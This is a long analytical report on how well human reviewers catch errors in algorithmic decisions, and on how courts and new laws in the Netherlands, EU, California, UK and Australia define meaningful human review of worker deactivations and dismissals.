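People did much better in a study where the system had a fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers listen to reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. From August 2016 they also saw a risk score between 1 and 20, which software calculated from government records. For the highest-risk cases, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop the matter.

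A technical glitch fed wrong values into the calculation, often zeros in place of the recorded values. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some were large. The researchers later recalculated the scores and, in a sample of 11,802 referrals, compared them with the scores call workers had seen. Among cases with displayed scores from 11 to 15, the workers investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the software had understated and about 30% of the others, which suggests they were not simply following the displayed score.

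The later home visits support the call workers' judgement. In the same range of scores, more than half of the investigated families with understated risk later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families. The comparison with the recalculated score shows that call workers could compensate for bad data, but not that they predicted harm better than the software would have with correct data. The result is therefore compatible with the findings on judges and hiring managers.

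The call workers were noticeably worse at catching errors when the software overstated a family's risk than when it understated it. They responded clearly to overstated scores only in the highest range. Even there, they investigated 57% of the cases that the software had wrongly marked for mandatory investigation, compared with 66% of all the cases it marked. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain some of this, but not the weak response at lower scores. A wrongly flagged worker is in the same position as a family whose risk was overstated, so the most encouraging study of human review gives weaker support for its use in correcting the kind of error that appeals exist to correct.

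The study was retrospective, so the researchers could not vary the working conditions to see which ones mattered. After talking to county staff, they pointed to several. Call workers could still hear the call and open the original records, which held the correct values, and they had time to do so. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. It is unclear whether people trained with the score from their first day would catch as much, which is important for any company whose reviewers have never judged a case without a flag.

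### Automation bias and the cost of disagreeing

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Appeals mostly involve the second kind, since the system has already flagged the worker, who is trying to show that the flag is wrong.

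People who have seen an algorithm make mistakes may instead start to ignore it, even when it would do better than they would. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have found this "algorithm aversion" mostly in forecasts of what people will do, and automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover. If that pattern holds, reviewers deciding whether a courier shared his account, also a question of fact, are more at risk of trusting the software too much.

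The strength of automation bias in an experiment depends on who takes part. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no knowledge of the subject and earned more by finishing quickly. Studies of experts doing work like their own found much weaker effects or none. These results are reassuring about specialist fraud investigators with manageable caseloads, but less so about Amazon's seasonal support staff, whose situation was closer to that of the online workers.

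Experience alone may not keep a reviewer alert. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called the problem "falling asleep at the wheel". If this also happens in appeals, more accurate flags could make reviewers less alert to the remaining mistakes.

A reviewer may also agree with a system for reasons other than trust in it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright finds this consistent with the idea that judges may expect less blame for a mistake that the algorithm also made. Reviewers of worker appeals could feel the same pressure.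 A reviewer who reinstates a driver accused of assault will be in serious trouble if the driver later assaults someone, but will probably never hear about a ban that was wrongly upheld.

More scrutiny of reviewers does not necessarily improve their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges answered to voters, who are more likely to notice a crime by someone released than a needless detention. An appeals team that answers only to the people who handle customer complaints may have similar incentives.

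### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, concludes from such evidence that lawmakers are relying on the wrong safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that officials be free to override it, and some demand "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which most people cannot do.

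A company or agency can easily get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Letting reviewers override the algorithm doesn't help if they override the wrong decisions. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight typically require reviewers to understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and others in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the output. He also objects to relying on review after the fact, because people have to ask for help after they have been harmed, and many lack the means or knowledge to do so.

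Green's second argument is that when everyone believes human oversight works, it makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts blame for its mistakes from the managers who chose it to the junior staff who were supposed to catch them. Wisconsin's Supreme Court, for instance, allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. Green shares the court's worries about errors and bias but rejects its remedy. He argues that if nobody trusts an algorithm without frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

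Green's argument would mean that an employer could answer complaints about a bad fraud detector by pointing to its appeals team instead of fixing the detector. The argument applies fairly well to Amazon, whose former managers told Bloomberg that the company expected mistaken firings. But Green wrote about governments, and his remedy fits them better. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to win public approval before using it. A private employer has no equivalent of a legislature to give that approval, although regulators or worker representatives could demand similar evidence.

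Green's objections also apply more strongly to human approval before a sanction than to appeals. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, agrees that human intervention can be counterproductive and doubts that there should be a general right to a human decision. But his alternatives include letting individuals challenge decisions afterwards, involving affected people in the design of a system, and reviewing its overall effects. He also suggests that the law could still forbid automating particular decisions, such as ending an employment contract.

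### Information, time and feedback

The main reply to Green is that the failures he lists come from reviewers working in bad conditions. He acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many algorithmic errors, and the Jobindex study appeared later. Defenders of oversight can argue that a reviewer with independent information, enough time and knowledge of past results does a different job from one who sees only a score, though the evidence that these conditions improve review is uneven.

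The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers information about the case itself. The call workers in Allegheny could consult records that the glitch had not affected, and the better bail judges apparently made good use of facts outside the risk score. Angelova and colleagues also cite research in which algorithmic predictions helped radiologists reach correct decisions only when they also had contextual information. Green's evidence suggests that explaining how the software reached its output, however, can make matters worse by giving a wrong answer a convincing reason. Reviewers do need to know which event triggered a flag, as Manjang's case showed, but they should then check the event itself.

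Reviewers may also need enough time to improve decisions, though there is less evidence for this. Call workers had time to inspect the records, and hurried reviewers can't phone anyone. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among people who interpret pathology images, describes earlier findings on time pressure as inconsistent and perhaps dependent on the task. Extra time probably helps little if a reviewer spends it rereading the same file.

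None of these studies directly tests whether feedback improves decisions, though Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could improve managers' choices by telling them how their hires turned out. Such feedback is difficult to provide in appeals because, as in the bail study, only one of the two possible decisions has results that can be observed. A reviewer who reinstates a courier may later learn of new complaints, but one who upholds a deactivation learns nothing more because the courier no longer works there. Reviewers who rely only on this feedback will therefore learn about their lenient mistakes but not their harsh ones. A company would have to look for the harsh ones, perhaps by having someone else investigate a sample of rejected appeals.

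*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes training reviewers on cases where the system is known to be wrong, and ensuring that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers when they work under a productivity target. Both proposals fit the evidence on effort and blame, but no trial in worker appeals supports either. The training would give reviewers some of the feedback they otherwise lack, since the trainer knows the right answer.

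### What carries over to worker appeals

Bail and hiring decisions are forecasts. Investigation cannot establish in advance whether a defendant will miss court, and statistical models are good at such questions because they learn from thousands of earlier cases. Most appeals concern past events, and a reviewer who checks can often find out whether the gate was locked, whether two people used the account, or whether Amazon had approved the leave. The poor record of human forecasters is therefore weak evidence against human review of appeals. The Allegheny result is more relevant, because staff there caught errors by looking at the underlying records. The bail study is, however, a good reason to distrust a reviewer's hunch when an appeal is about future conduct, such as whether a driver with a history of complaints is safe to reinstate.

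Appeals also differ from first decisions because the worker has had a chance to respond. The judges had little from the defendant beyond a report, and the participants in Wilson's experiment could not question an applicant. A worker's account may expose an error, but it may also be untrue, and how much it improves accuracy overall is unknown. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian consultation on AI ethics and found broad agreement that people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions much as they challenge human ones. The study did not measure how often appeals reach the right answer.

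None of these studies compares remote and local reviewers of worker appeals, but they show that the performance of remote reviewers can vary widely. Allegheny's call workers, who worked on a hotline and had both the caller's account and the records, corrected many of the software's errors. Most of the bail judges decided from a report, asked the defendant nothing and did worse than the algorithm. The two groups differed in both their tasks and their information, so comparing them cannot show how much the questioning mattered. A direct test would randomly assign similar appeals to reviewers at the workplace or elsewhere, give both groups the same records and the same chance to question the worker, and then independently investigate which decisions were right.

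## How Dutch courts judged Uber's remote reviews

Dutch judges have examined one remote review team, at Uber, and reached opposite conclusions about it. EU law restricts decisions that software makes alone, so the judges had to decide whether the team's staff took a real part in removing drivers from the app. They did not measure how often the team was right.

### Article 22 and the 2018 guidance

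Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions include explicit consent, but a company that relies on consent must still let the person contest the decision. When the drivers first sued, the law firm Ropes & Gray expected their case to be a significant test of these safeguards.

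Article 22 protects self-employed people as well as employees. This helps drivers, whose employment status is often in dispute. In January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to classify all Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound.

The word "solely" matters because of the loophole that Green described, in which a company adds a person who approves everything. The Article 29 Working Party, then the group of EU data protection regulators, addressed this in guidance it finished revising in February 2018. According to the summary in Metikoš (2023), *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. A decision is therefore solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, even if somebody signed it off.

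The guidance also gives an example, quoted in lecture slides by the Leiden law professor Zwenne (2022), in which software in effect produces a recommendation about someone. If a person reviews the recommendation and considers other factors in making the final decision, the decision is not solely automated. Nothing in the example depends on where the reviewer works or whether they speak to the person concerned, and the other factors could all come from a file.

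### Uber's two-person review

Uber's process appeared to meet this standard. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud. Uber's operational risk team in Kraków then investigated. Under the team's protocols, staff were to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output to confirm or rule out fraud. Two members of the team had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

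Four drivers whom Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud argued that the software had really made the decision. The Amsterdam District Court rejected that claim on 11 March 2021. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court relied on Uber's explanation of the process and found "meaningful human intervention". An Uber spokesperson welcomed that finding in Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*.

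Two of the four drivers did win access to the personal data behind their deactivations. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the ruling, explains that Uber had not specified what these drivers had done, so they couldn't check whether Uber had used their data correctly. This is in tension with the finding on human involvement, because drivers who don't know the accusation can hardly give reviewers an innocent explanation. Whatever other facts the Kraków staff considered in those two cases, they probably did not hear the driver's side.

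The same court had ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers fifteen days earlier, on 24 February, in a separate case. The court described those dismissals as solely automated, but this was a default judgment, which a court gives when the defendant does not appear. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before the report, and blamed the drivers' lawyers for not following proper procedure. Uber called the judgment "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) dates the order to 14 April, when the press reported it. Because Uber presented no evidence, the judgment helps little in working out what a human review must involve.

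### The appeal ruling of April 2023

The four drivers from the March case appealed. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, three were based in the UK and one in Portugal, and James Farrar's organisation, Worker Info Exchange, supported them. They could sue in Amsterdam because Uber has its European headquarters there.

The Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023. It readily found that the decisions were serious enough for Article 22, because the drivers could no longer work through the app and Uber had ended their contracts. It also found that Uber had profiled three of them by using the software's data to assess their reliability and behaviour. It still had to decide whether the Kraków team had played a meaningful part.

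Uber maintained that one or more people in Kraków had investigated each of these three drivers' cases by hand, but the court was not persuaded. Uber had not shown that their work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*, or explained how the staff had influenced the outcome. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent.

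The two courts heard much the same description of the process, including a protocol that told staff to consider other facts but did not establish that they had considered any. The district court accepted the description as sufficient, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done in these cases.

Under Dutch civil procedure, a party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, so drivers would have to prove what happened in an office they have never seen. Under the GDPR, however, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complied. Slides on Zwenneblog (2023) include the question of whether the ruling partly reverses the burden of proof, but do not answer it. Either way, Uber lost on this point because it could not provide enough evidence, and an employer that keeps no record of its reviewers' work takes the same risk.

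The ruling is also less damning than some summaries suggest. The court found that Uber failed to show the reviews were much more than a symbolic act, whereas Eurofound reports that the court found they were only that. The actual finding leaves open the possibility that the Kraków staff investigated carefully and Uber documented it badly. Another company with a similar team and better records might win.

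Sources appear to give different case numbers for the deactivation judgment. Metikoš cites ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793 for the refusal of one driver's request, which suggests that 793 is the deactivation case. WageIndicator lists that case as 796 and gives 793 to a separate Uber appeal about pay and trip allocation. Its page on the deactivation case also says the appeal court found that people were meaningfully involved in every case. That was the lower court's conclusion, and it contradicts the page's own summary of the reasoning.

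### Three drivers without a hearing and one with an interview

The fourth driver lost on Article 22, and the reason is the most useful part of the case for anyone designing an appeal process.

Uber sent all four drivers a message that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, and told each of them that the decision was final. The messages to three of them gave no details of the alleged fraud. The court saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three to hear their side or given them any other chance to present it. The message to the fourth driver described the behaviour. Uber also said it had held a personal interview with this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute that. The court found that the interview made it sufficiently plausible that a person had really intervened.

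An interview understandably carries a lot of weight as evidence of human review. When a reviewer only reads the data that triggered the flag and agrees with the software, an outsider cannot tell how carefully the reviewer considered the case, if at all. An interviewer has to put the allegation to the driver and hear the answer, which may include information the software did not have. The driver also knows whether the interview took place, so the company's account is not the only evidence of the review.

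The court relied on the interview in one driver's case and the lack of any evidence of contact in the others. Distance does not explain the different outcomes, since all four drivers worked through the same app and Uber described the same software and risk team to the court. The court did not hold that the reviewers should have worked in London or Lisbon. By the same reasoning, moving the team to London would not have helped Uber if the staff there had also approved flags without contacting anyone. A documented phone call from Kraków might have helped. This is an inference from four cases, not a rule that the court laid down, but it agrees with the evidence from Allegheny and the bail courts that remote reviewers can differ greatly in what they know.

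The court based its finding of human intervention in the fourth driver's case on the interview, although the driver had also received a more specific message. A specific notice shows that the company knows what it is accusing the worker of, but software could also fill in those details from a template.

### What the ruling leaves undecided

The ruling does not establish that every review must include an interview. In the cases of the three drivers, Uber failed to explain what its staff had contributed or to show any contact. The guidance's example suggests that detailed notes could have been enough if they showed that a reviewer had checked the trips, considered an innocent explanation and rejected it for stated reasons. BDK Advokati's commentary goes further and treats a real opportunity to be heard before the decision as a requirement. That is sensible advice for employers, but the result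 in these four cases doesn't depend on it.

The court also had little reason to examine the quality of the interview, because both sides accepted that it had taken place. A company might therefore try to satisfy the test with a brief call in which someone reads out the allegation, notes a denial and changes nothing. The 2018 guidance offers some protection against this because it requires that the person involved be able to change the decision. The agent who took Alexandru's call about his fraud warning could not even escalate it, so a call like that would hardly be meaningful review.

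Uber interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, so the case also does not settle whether a thorough appeal afterwards can make up for a first decision made without meaningful human involvement. It also leaves open whether exchanging written messages would count as hearing the driver. Both questions matter to companies that remove workers first and then invite them to appeal through the app.

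The court did not clear the three drivers of fraud. Its finding about the fourth does not mean that Uber was right to deactivate that account, because a reviewer can play a meaningful part in a mistaken decision. The drivers had asked for information on appeal, and the court ordered Uber to provide information to the three but did not order it to reinstate them.

### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company whether it makes automated decisions about them and, if so, for meaningful information about the logic involved. The court interpreted this right as covering only decisions made solely by automated means. The three drivers could therefore demand an explanation of how the system had judged them. The court did not find that Uber had wrongly refused the fourth driver an explanation.

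Metikoš, a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks this reading is too narrow. The court admitted that the Dutch text could also cover partly automated decisions, but relied on the English and French versions to exclude them. He argues that those versions are just as ambiguous, and cites a 2020 case in which Austria's regulator granted an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated. He still finds the court's view understandable because the provision is so badly drafted.

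His practical objection is strong, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes, and the worker then has just as much reason to want an explanation as when the decision is fully automated. On the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine human step doesn't have to explain how the software contributed. The worker can still request the personal data behind the decision, as two drivers successfully did in 2021, but a list of trips may not show which pattern looked suspicious.

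Uber argued that explaining its fraud detection would expose trade secrets and help people evade it. The court held that this could not justify withholding everything. Uber had to disclose the factors in the decision and their relative weight at an aggregate level, but not the software itself.

The court decided two other appeals on the same day and largely granted the requests for information in both. One came from six UK-based Uber drivers who wanted access to their data, including how Uber matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. The other was against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, and covered a "fraud probability score" and an earnings profile, according to WageIndicator. Ola had already lost part of its case in the district court in March 2021, when the judges ordered it to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe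 that as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. Neither appeal depended on whether anyone had spoken to a driver before a deactivation, so they add little on human review.

### The 2023 penalty and the cancellation-fee rule

On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to give two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal, the explanation it had been ordered to provide. The fullest account is *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which was on the winning side. The court refused to cap the penalty, which was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 represents 146 days of non-compliance.

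According to the union, Uber responded to the order with more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, and none about the profiling or the logic of the software. Uber also argued again that people had made the decisions. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, rejected this and suggested that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid revealing its business model. Eurofound's record of the case lists only the October ruling since the appeal, and no later decision overturning the penalty.

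For another driver, the same court found Uber's explanation clear and, for the time being, sufficient. An automated rule had used the number of cancellation fees the driver received, the number of trips the driver completed, and the ratio between the two over a given period. It flagged possible fraud because the driver had collected a disproportionate number of fees in a short time.

The ratio does not distinguish a driver who avoids passengers to collect the cancellation fees from one who often waits outside a crowded station where passengers can't find the car. A driver who knows about the ratio might be able to clear this up by explaining where the cancellations happened, and a reviewer could then compare that explanation with the trip locations and messages to passengers.

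Uber's worry about evasion has some force, because a driver who knew the exact threshold could stay just below it. But the explanation that satisfied the court gave only the factors and why they pointed to fraud, and a worker can explain a run of cancellations without knowing the threshold.

### The 2026 fine for automatic blocks

The €825 million fine that the Dutch privacy regulator imposed in August 2026 concerns an earlier point in the process. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, which cooperated on the case, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch regulator found no human intervention in these decisions. The statement does not list permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Kraków team handled.

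The regulator treated a temporary block as a decision in its own right because it immediately stops the driver's income. If that view is upheld, a company that properly interviews drivers before permanently deactivating them could still break the law by letting software block their accounts until the interview. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Uber has stopped these automatic deactivations and appealed against the fine.

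## What current laws require of a human review

The Dutch judges had to infer from one word, "solely", what a human reviewer must do. Rules adopted since 2024 in the EU, California, the UK, Australia and at the International Labour Organization are more explicit, specifying who may take the decision, what evidence the reviewer can use or how soon the worker must get an answer. None requires the reviewer to be near the worker. They differ on whether the reviewer must hear the worker's side, and a reviewer who only read the case file could comply with most of them.

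### The EU Platform Work Directive

Directive 2024/2831 (official text on EUR-Lex) applies to platforms that organise work performed in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some of its rights protect only people who are, or should be, classified as employees, but its chapter on algorithmic management also covers the self-employed.

That chapter applies to systems that "take or support" decisions, which is a much broader scope than the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A platform must therefore give the worker an explanation even when a person made the decision with the software's help. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not require this under the GDPR.

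Article 10(5), the main rule on sanctions, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. Automatic temporary blocks of the kind that led to Uber's Dutch fine would also break this rule. But the article does not specify how much the person must look at before deciding.

Article 10(2) sets higher standards for the staff who oversee the systems. They need the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. Without this protection, reviewers may agree with the software because disagreeing is risky for them. However, it applies to people with "the function of oversight and evaluation", and the text does not expressly extend it to whoever takes the decision under Article 10(5). A platform could argue that the agent who approves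 deactivations is not one of its overseers. National laws could close this gap by applying the same standards to both.

Article 11 sets out what the worker gets:

- an oral or written explanation of any decision that software took or supported
- a contact person with whom to discuss and clarify "the facts, circumstances and reasons"
- written reasons for a suspension, a termination or a refusal to pay, no later than the day the decision takes effect
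- a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks of asking for a review.

The contact person would have helped Alexandru, the London driver whose phone agent could not tell him why Uber suspected fraud. The platform must give contact persons the competence, training and authority for their function, but that function is to discuss and clarify decisions, so the platform may not have to let contact persons reverse them.

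Article 11 is titled "Human review", but its paragraph on review requests does not state who must carry out the review. It does not require a different person from the one who made the first decision, or a conversation with the worker. Given the title, a platform that left the review to a chatbot would have trouble defending that in court, but one that sent the case back to the same person would have a better chance.

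If a decision infringes the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off. The platform has two weeks to reply to a request for review, counted from the request, but two weeks from "the adoption of the decision" to make a correction. If that phrase means the original decision, a driver who asks for a review on the tenth day after it might get a reply on the 24th, ten days after the correction was due.

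Workers can also challenge decisions outside the company. Member states must provide impartial dispute resolution, and courts must be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential information. Data protection regulators can impose fines up to the GDPR maximum.

Some self-employed workers may not get the contact person, the written reasons or the two-week reply, because Article 11 excludes people who also count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation. The term broadly means those who sell goods or services to consumers through an online marketplace as a business. Article 10 has no such exclusion, so a human would still have to make the decision to suspend them.

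A reviewer could probably comply with the directive without ever contacting the worker. One employee could decide from the file, a second could talk to the worker, and a third could write the reply. The directive guarantees the worker someone to talk to, but not that the person who decides will learn what the worker said. Requiring a substantiated reply gives some protection. Amazon's reply to Stephen Normandin, for example, would be hard to defend as substantiated because it did not mention the locked gates he had written about.

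A directive works mainly through national law, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass the laws this one requires. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), a campaign group, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so by late November. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline. The European Commission can take late governments to the EU Court of Justice, which in 2025 fined Germany €34 million for delays in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers.

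These fines go to the EU and don't help a driver who has lost an account. In a country without a national law implementing the directive, that driver generally can't enforce it against a private company and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR and existing employment or contract law. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting to see whether it will.

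### California's SB 947

California's law covers ordinary employees, whom the EU directive leaves out unless they work through a platform. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. Under section 1526.7 of the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers have to comply from 1 July 2027.

It applies to private and public employers, and to any "automated decision system" that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. Its rules on human review cover only discipline and termination, and depend on how much the employer relied on the software. An employer may not rely "solely" on a system for such a decision. An employer that relies "primarily" on the output must direct a human to corroborate the decision, that is, to find support for it in other evidence or in the underlying data.

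The law does not define "primarily". A warehouse that dismisses everyone in the bottom tenth of a productivity ranking clearly relies primarily on the ranking. It is less clear whether a supervisor who reads a low score, recalls two late arrivals and recommends dismissal has relied primarily on the score. According to a legal note for employers (National Law Review, 2026), the courts will probably have to settle the question.

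An employer can't avoid the duty just by claiming that the software played a minor part. Once an employee's side has shown that the employer used a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause refers first to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and later to a "disciplinary or termination decision", so an employer might argue that the shift in the burden of proof does not apply to dismissals, although the legislature probably did not intend this.

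The reviewer may corroborate a decision with the data behind the output or with other relevant information. The law lists supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples. A personnel file could show approved medical leave that the attendance software had missed, and checking it would have prevented some of the dismissals that Amazon's human resources staff described to the New York Times.

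Other items on the list are weaker. A supervisor who has watched the same productivity dashboard all year may write an evaluation that repeats it, which would add little or no independent evidence. Witness interviews "may include relevant online customer reviews", so reading a customer's comment might count as an interview without anyone questioning the customer.

The reviewer does not have to use any of these sources. Suppose a system flags a warehouse worker for picking too few items, and a reviewer in another city checks the scanner records and finds that the count is right. This may be enough, because the law lets the reviewer rely on the data that produced the output. If the scanner was broken for two hours, the count would still be accurate but would be misleading about the worker's effort.

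The law partly covers this situation. An employer may not use an output that it can't corroborate, or that the reviewer has concluded is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading". A reviewer who learned about the broken scanner should reject the score as incomplete or misleading. But the law does not require the reviewer to ask whether the equipment was working, so this protection depends on information that may never be in the file.

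The employee must receive, at the same time as the decision, a separate written notice stating that the employer relied primarily on a software system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must also name a person to contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate. The employee can then request a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The law sets no deadline for supplying the description and creates no right to an internal appeal, so the contact person may explain the decision without reopening it.

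California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, order temporary relief and issue citations, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Public prosecutors can also sue for injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. According to National Law Review, employees have no standalone right to sue, but they may try to use a separate statute that lets workers enforce the labour code on the state's behalf.

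The largest omission is gig workers. In June 2026 the bill still applied to "deactivation" decisions, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). The final version applies its duties to discipline and termination of employees, does not mention independent contractors, and retains "deactivation" only in the clause on proof. A driver whose contract calls them a contractor but who is legally an employee could still claim protection, but would first have to win the dispute over their status. The EU directive avoids that problem by giving its algorithmic management rights to both employees and independent contractors.

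Unions can also agree to waive the law, but only in a collective agreement that does so clearly, sets pay and working conditions, and provides protection from algorithmic management. A union might do this in return for a stronger appeal process of its own.

### The UK's new rules on automated decisions

UK law has become more permissive. The UK's version of Article 22 used to prohibit most solely automated decisions with serious effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes the change as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Like the old rule, the new ones protect both employees and the self-employed, because they concern the use of personal data.

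The statute now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase also used in the parallel rules for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). An employer therefore can't avoid the safeguards by having someone approve every flag without looking. But if the involvement is meaningful, these particular safeguards do not apply.

An employer that automates a significant decision must tell the worker and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Software could therefore deactivate a courier's account immediately, with a person looking at the case only after the courier complained. The EU directive prohibits this by requiring a human to decide before the account closes. UK rules remain stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone, which could affect face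 checks like the one Pa Edrissa Manjang failed.

Whether a decision counts as automated depends partly on when a human gets involved. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises that a person must be able to influence a decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. On that reading, a later appeal is a safeguard for an automated decision and does not turn it into a human one. The Uber judgment left open whether a later appeal can have that effect.

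The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted guidance on what counts as meaningful human review. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) describes the text of 31 March 2026 as a draft for consultation, and the older version remains available until the new one is final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) expected a final version that summer. An employer designing a process from the draft should check whether the final text differs.

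The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published with the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator reason to be specific.

A UK reviewer could comply without phoning the worker or the workplace. If the review follows an automated decision, the worker must be able to give their side, but they can do so in writing. Articles 22A to 22D do not require the reviewer to look for facts that the worker has not supplied. The right to respond is therefore more useful when the employer's information is specific.

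### Australia's deactivation code

Australia is the clearest case where a reviewer can't decide from the original file alone. A law passed in 2024 lets platform workers challenge an unfair deactivation before the Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that reinstated the Uber driver accused of dangerous driving. The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code sets the procedure platforms must follow.

The law protects "employee-like" workers, mainly contractors whose work resembles an employee's, but only after six months of regular work through the platform. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant* (2026) summarises the case of an Uber driver who started on 8 November 2025 and lost his account on 3 May 2026. He was five days short of six months, so the Commission dismissed his application without considering whether Uber had treated him fairly.

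The procedure begins with a preliminary notice, and the worker can reply before the platform decides. In *Hotak v Rasier Pacific*, a case about an alleged safety incident, the Fair Work Commission recorded that Uber issued this notice on 29 March 2025. The driver replied in writing the same day, and Uber sent its final notice on 8 April. The reviewer therefore had the driver's account before deciding, whereas the Kraków team apparently had no such account in the three Dutch cases that Uber lost.

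HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* draws several obligations from a ruling against Uber Eats. A human with real authority to change the outcome must genuinely consider the worker's response. The platform must communicate its performance standards, and how it measures them, before it applies them. It must also tell the worker the outcome as soon as reasonably practicable. A team that sent everyone the same rejection, as Amazon Flex drivers described, would struggle to show that it had considered each worker's response.

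Platforms have had trouble with the notices. A warning must tell workers that they can get help from a union delegate or employee, and a general reference to help from "a person" does not satisfy the Code. Telling workers what is alleged matters more for accuracy, since a platform could get this wording wrong and still investigate carefully. In *Zeeshan Aslam Khan v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), which involved complaints of sexual misconduct against an Uber Eats courier, the Fair Work Commission found that the company had not complied with the Code and ordered it to restore his access. Fair Work Mate's *[2026] FWC 48* (2026) reports that Uber Eats had not given him enough information about the complaints.

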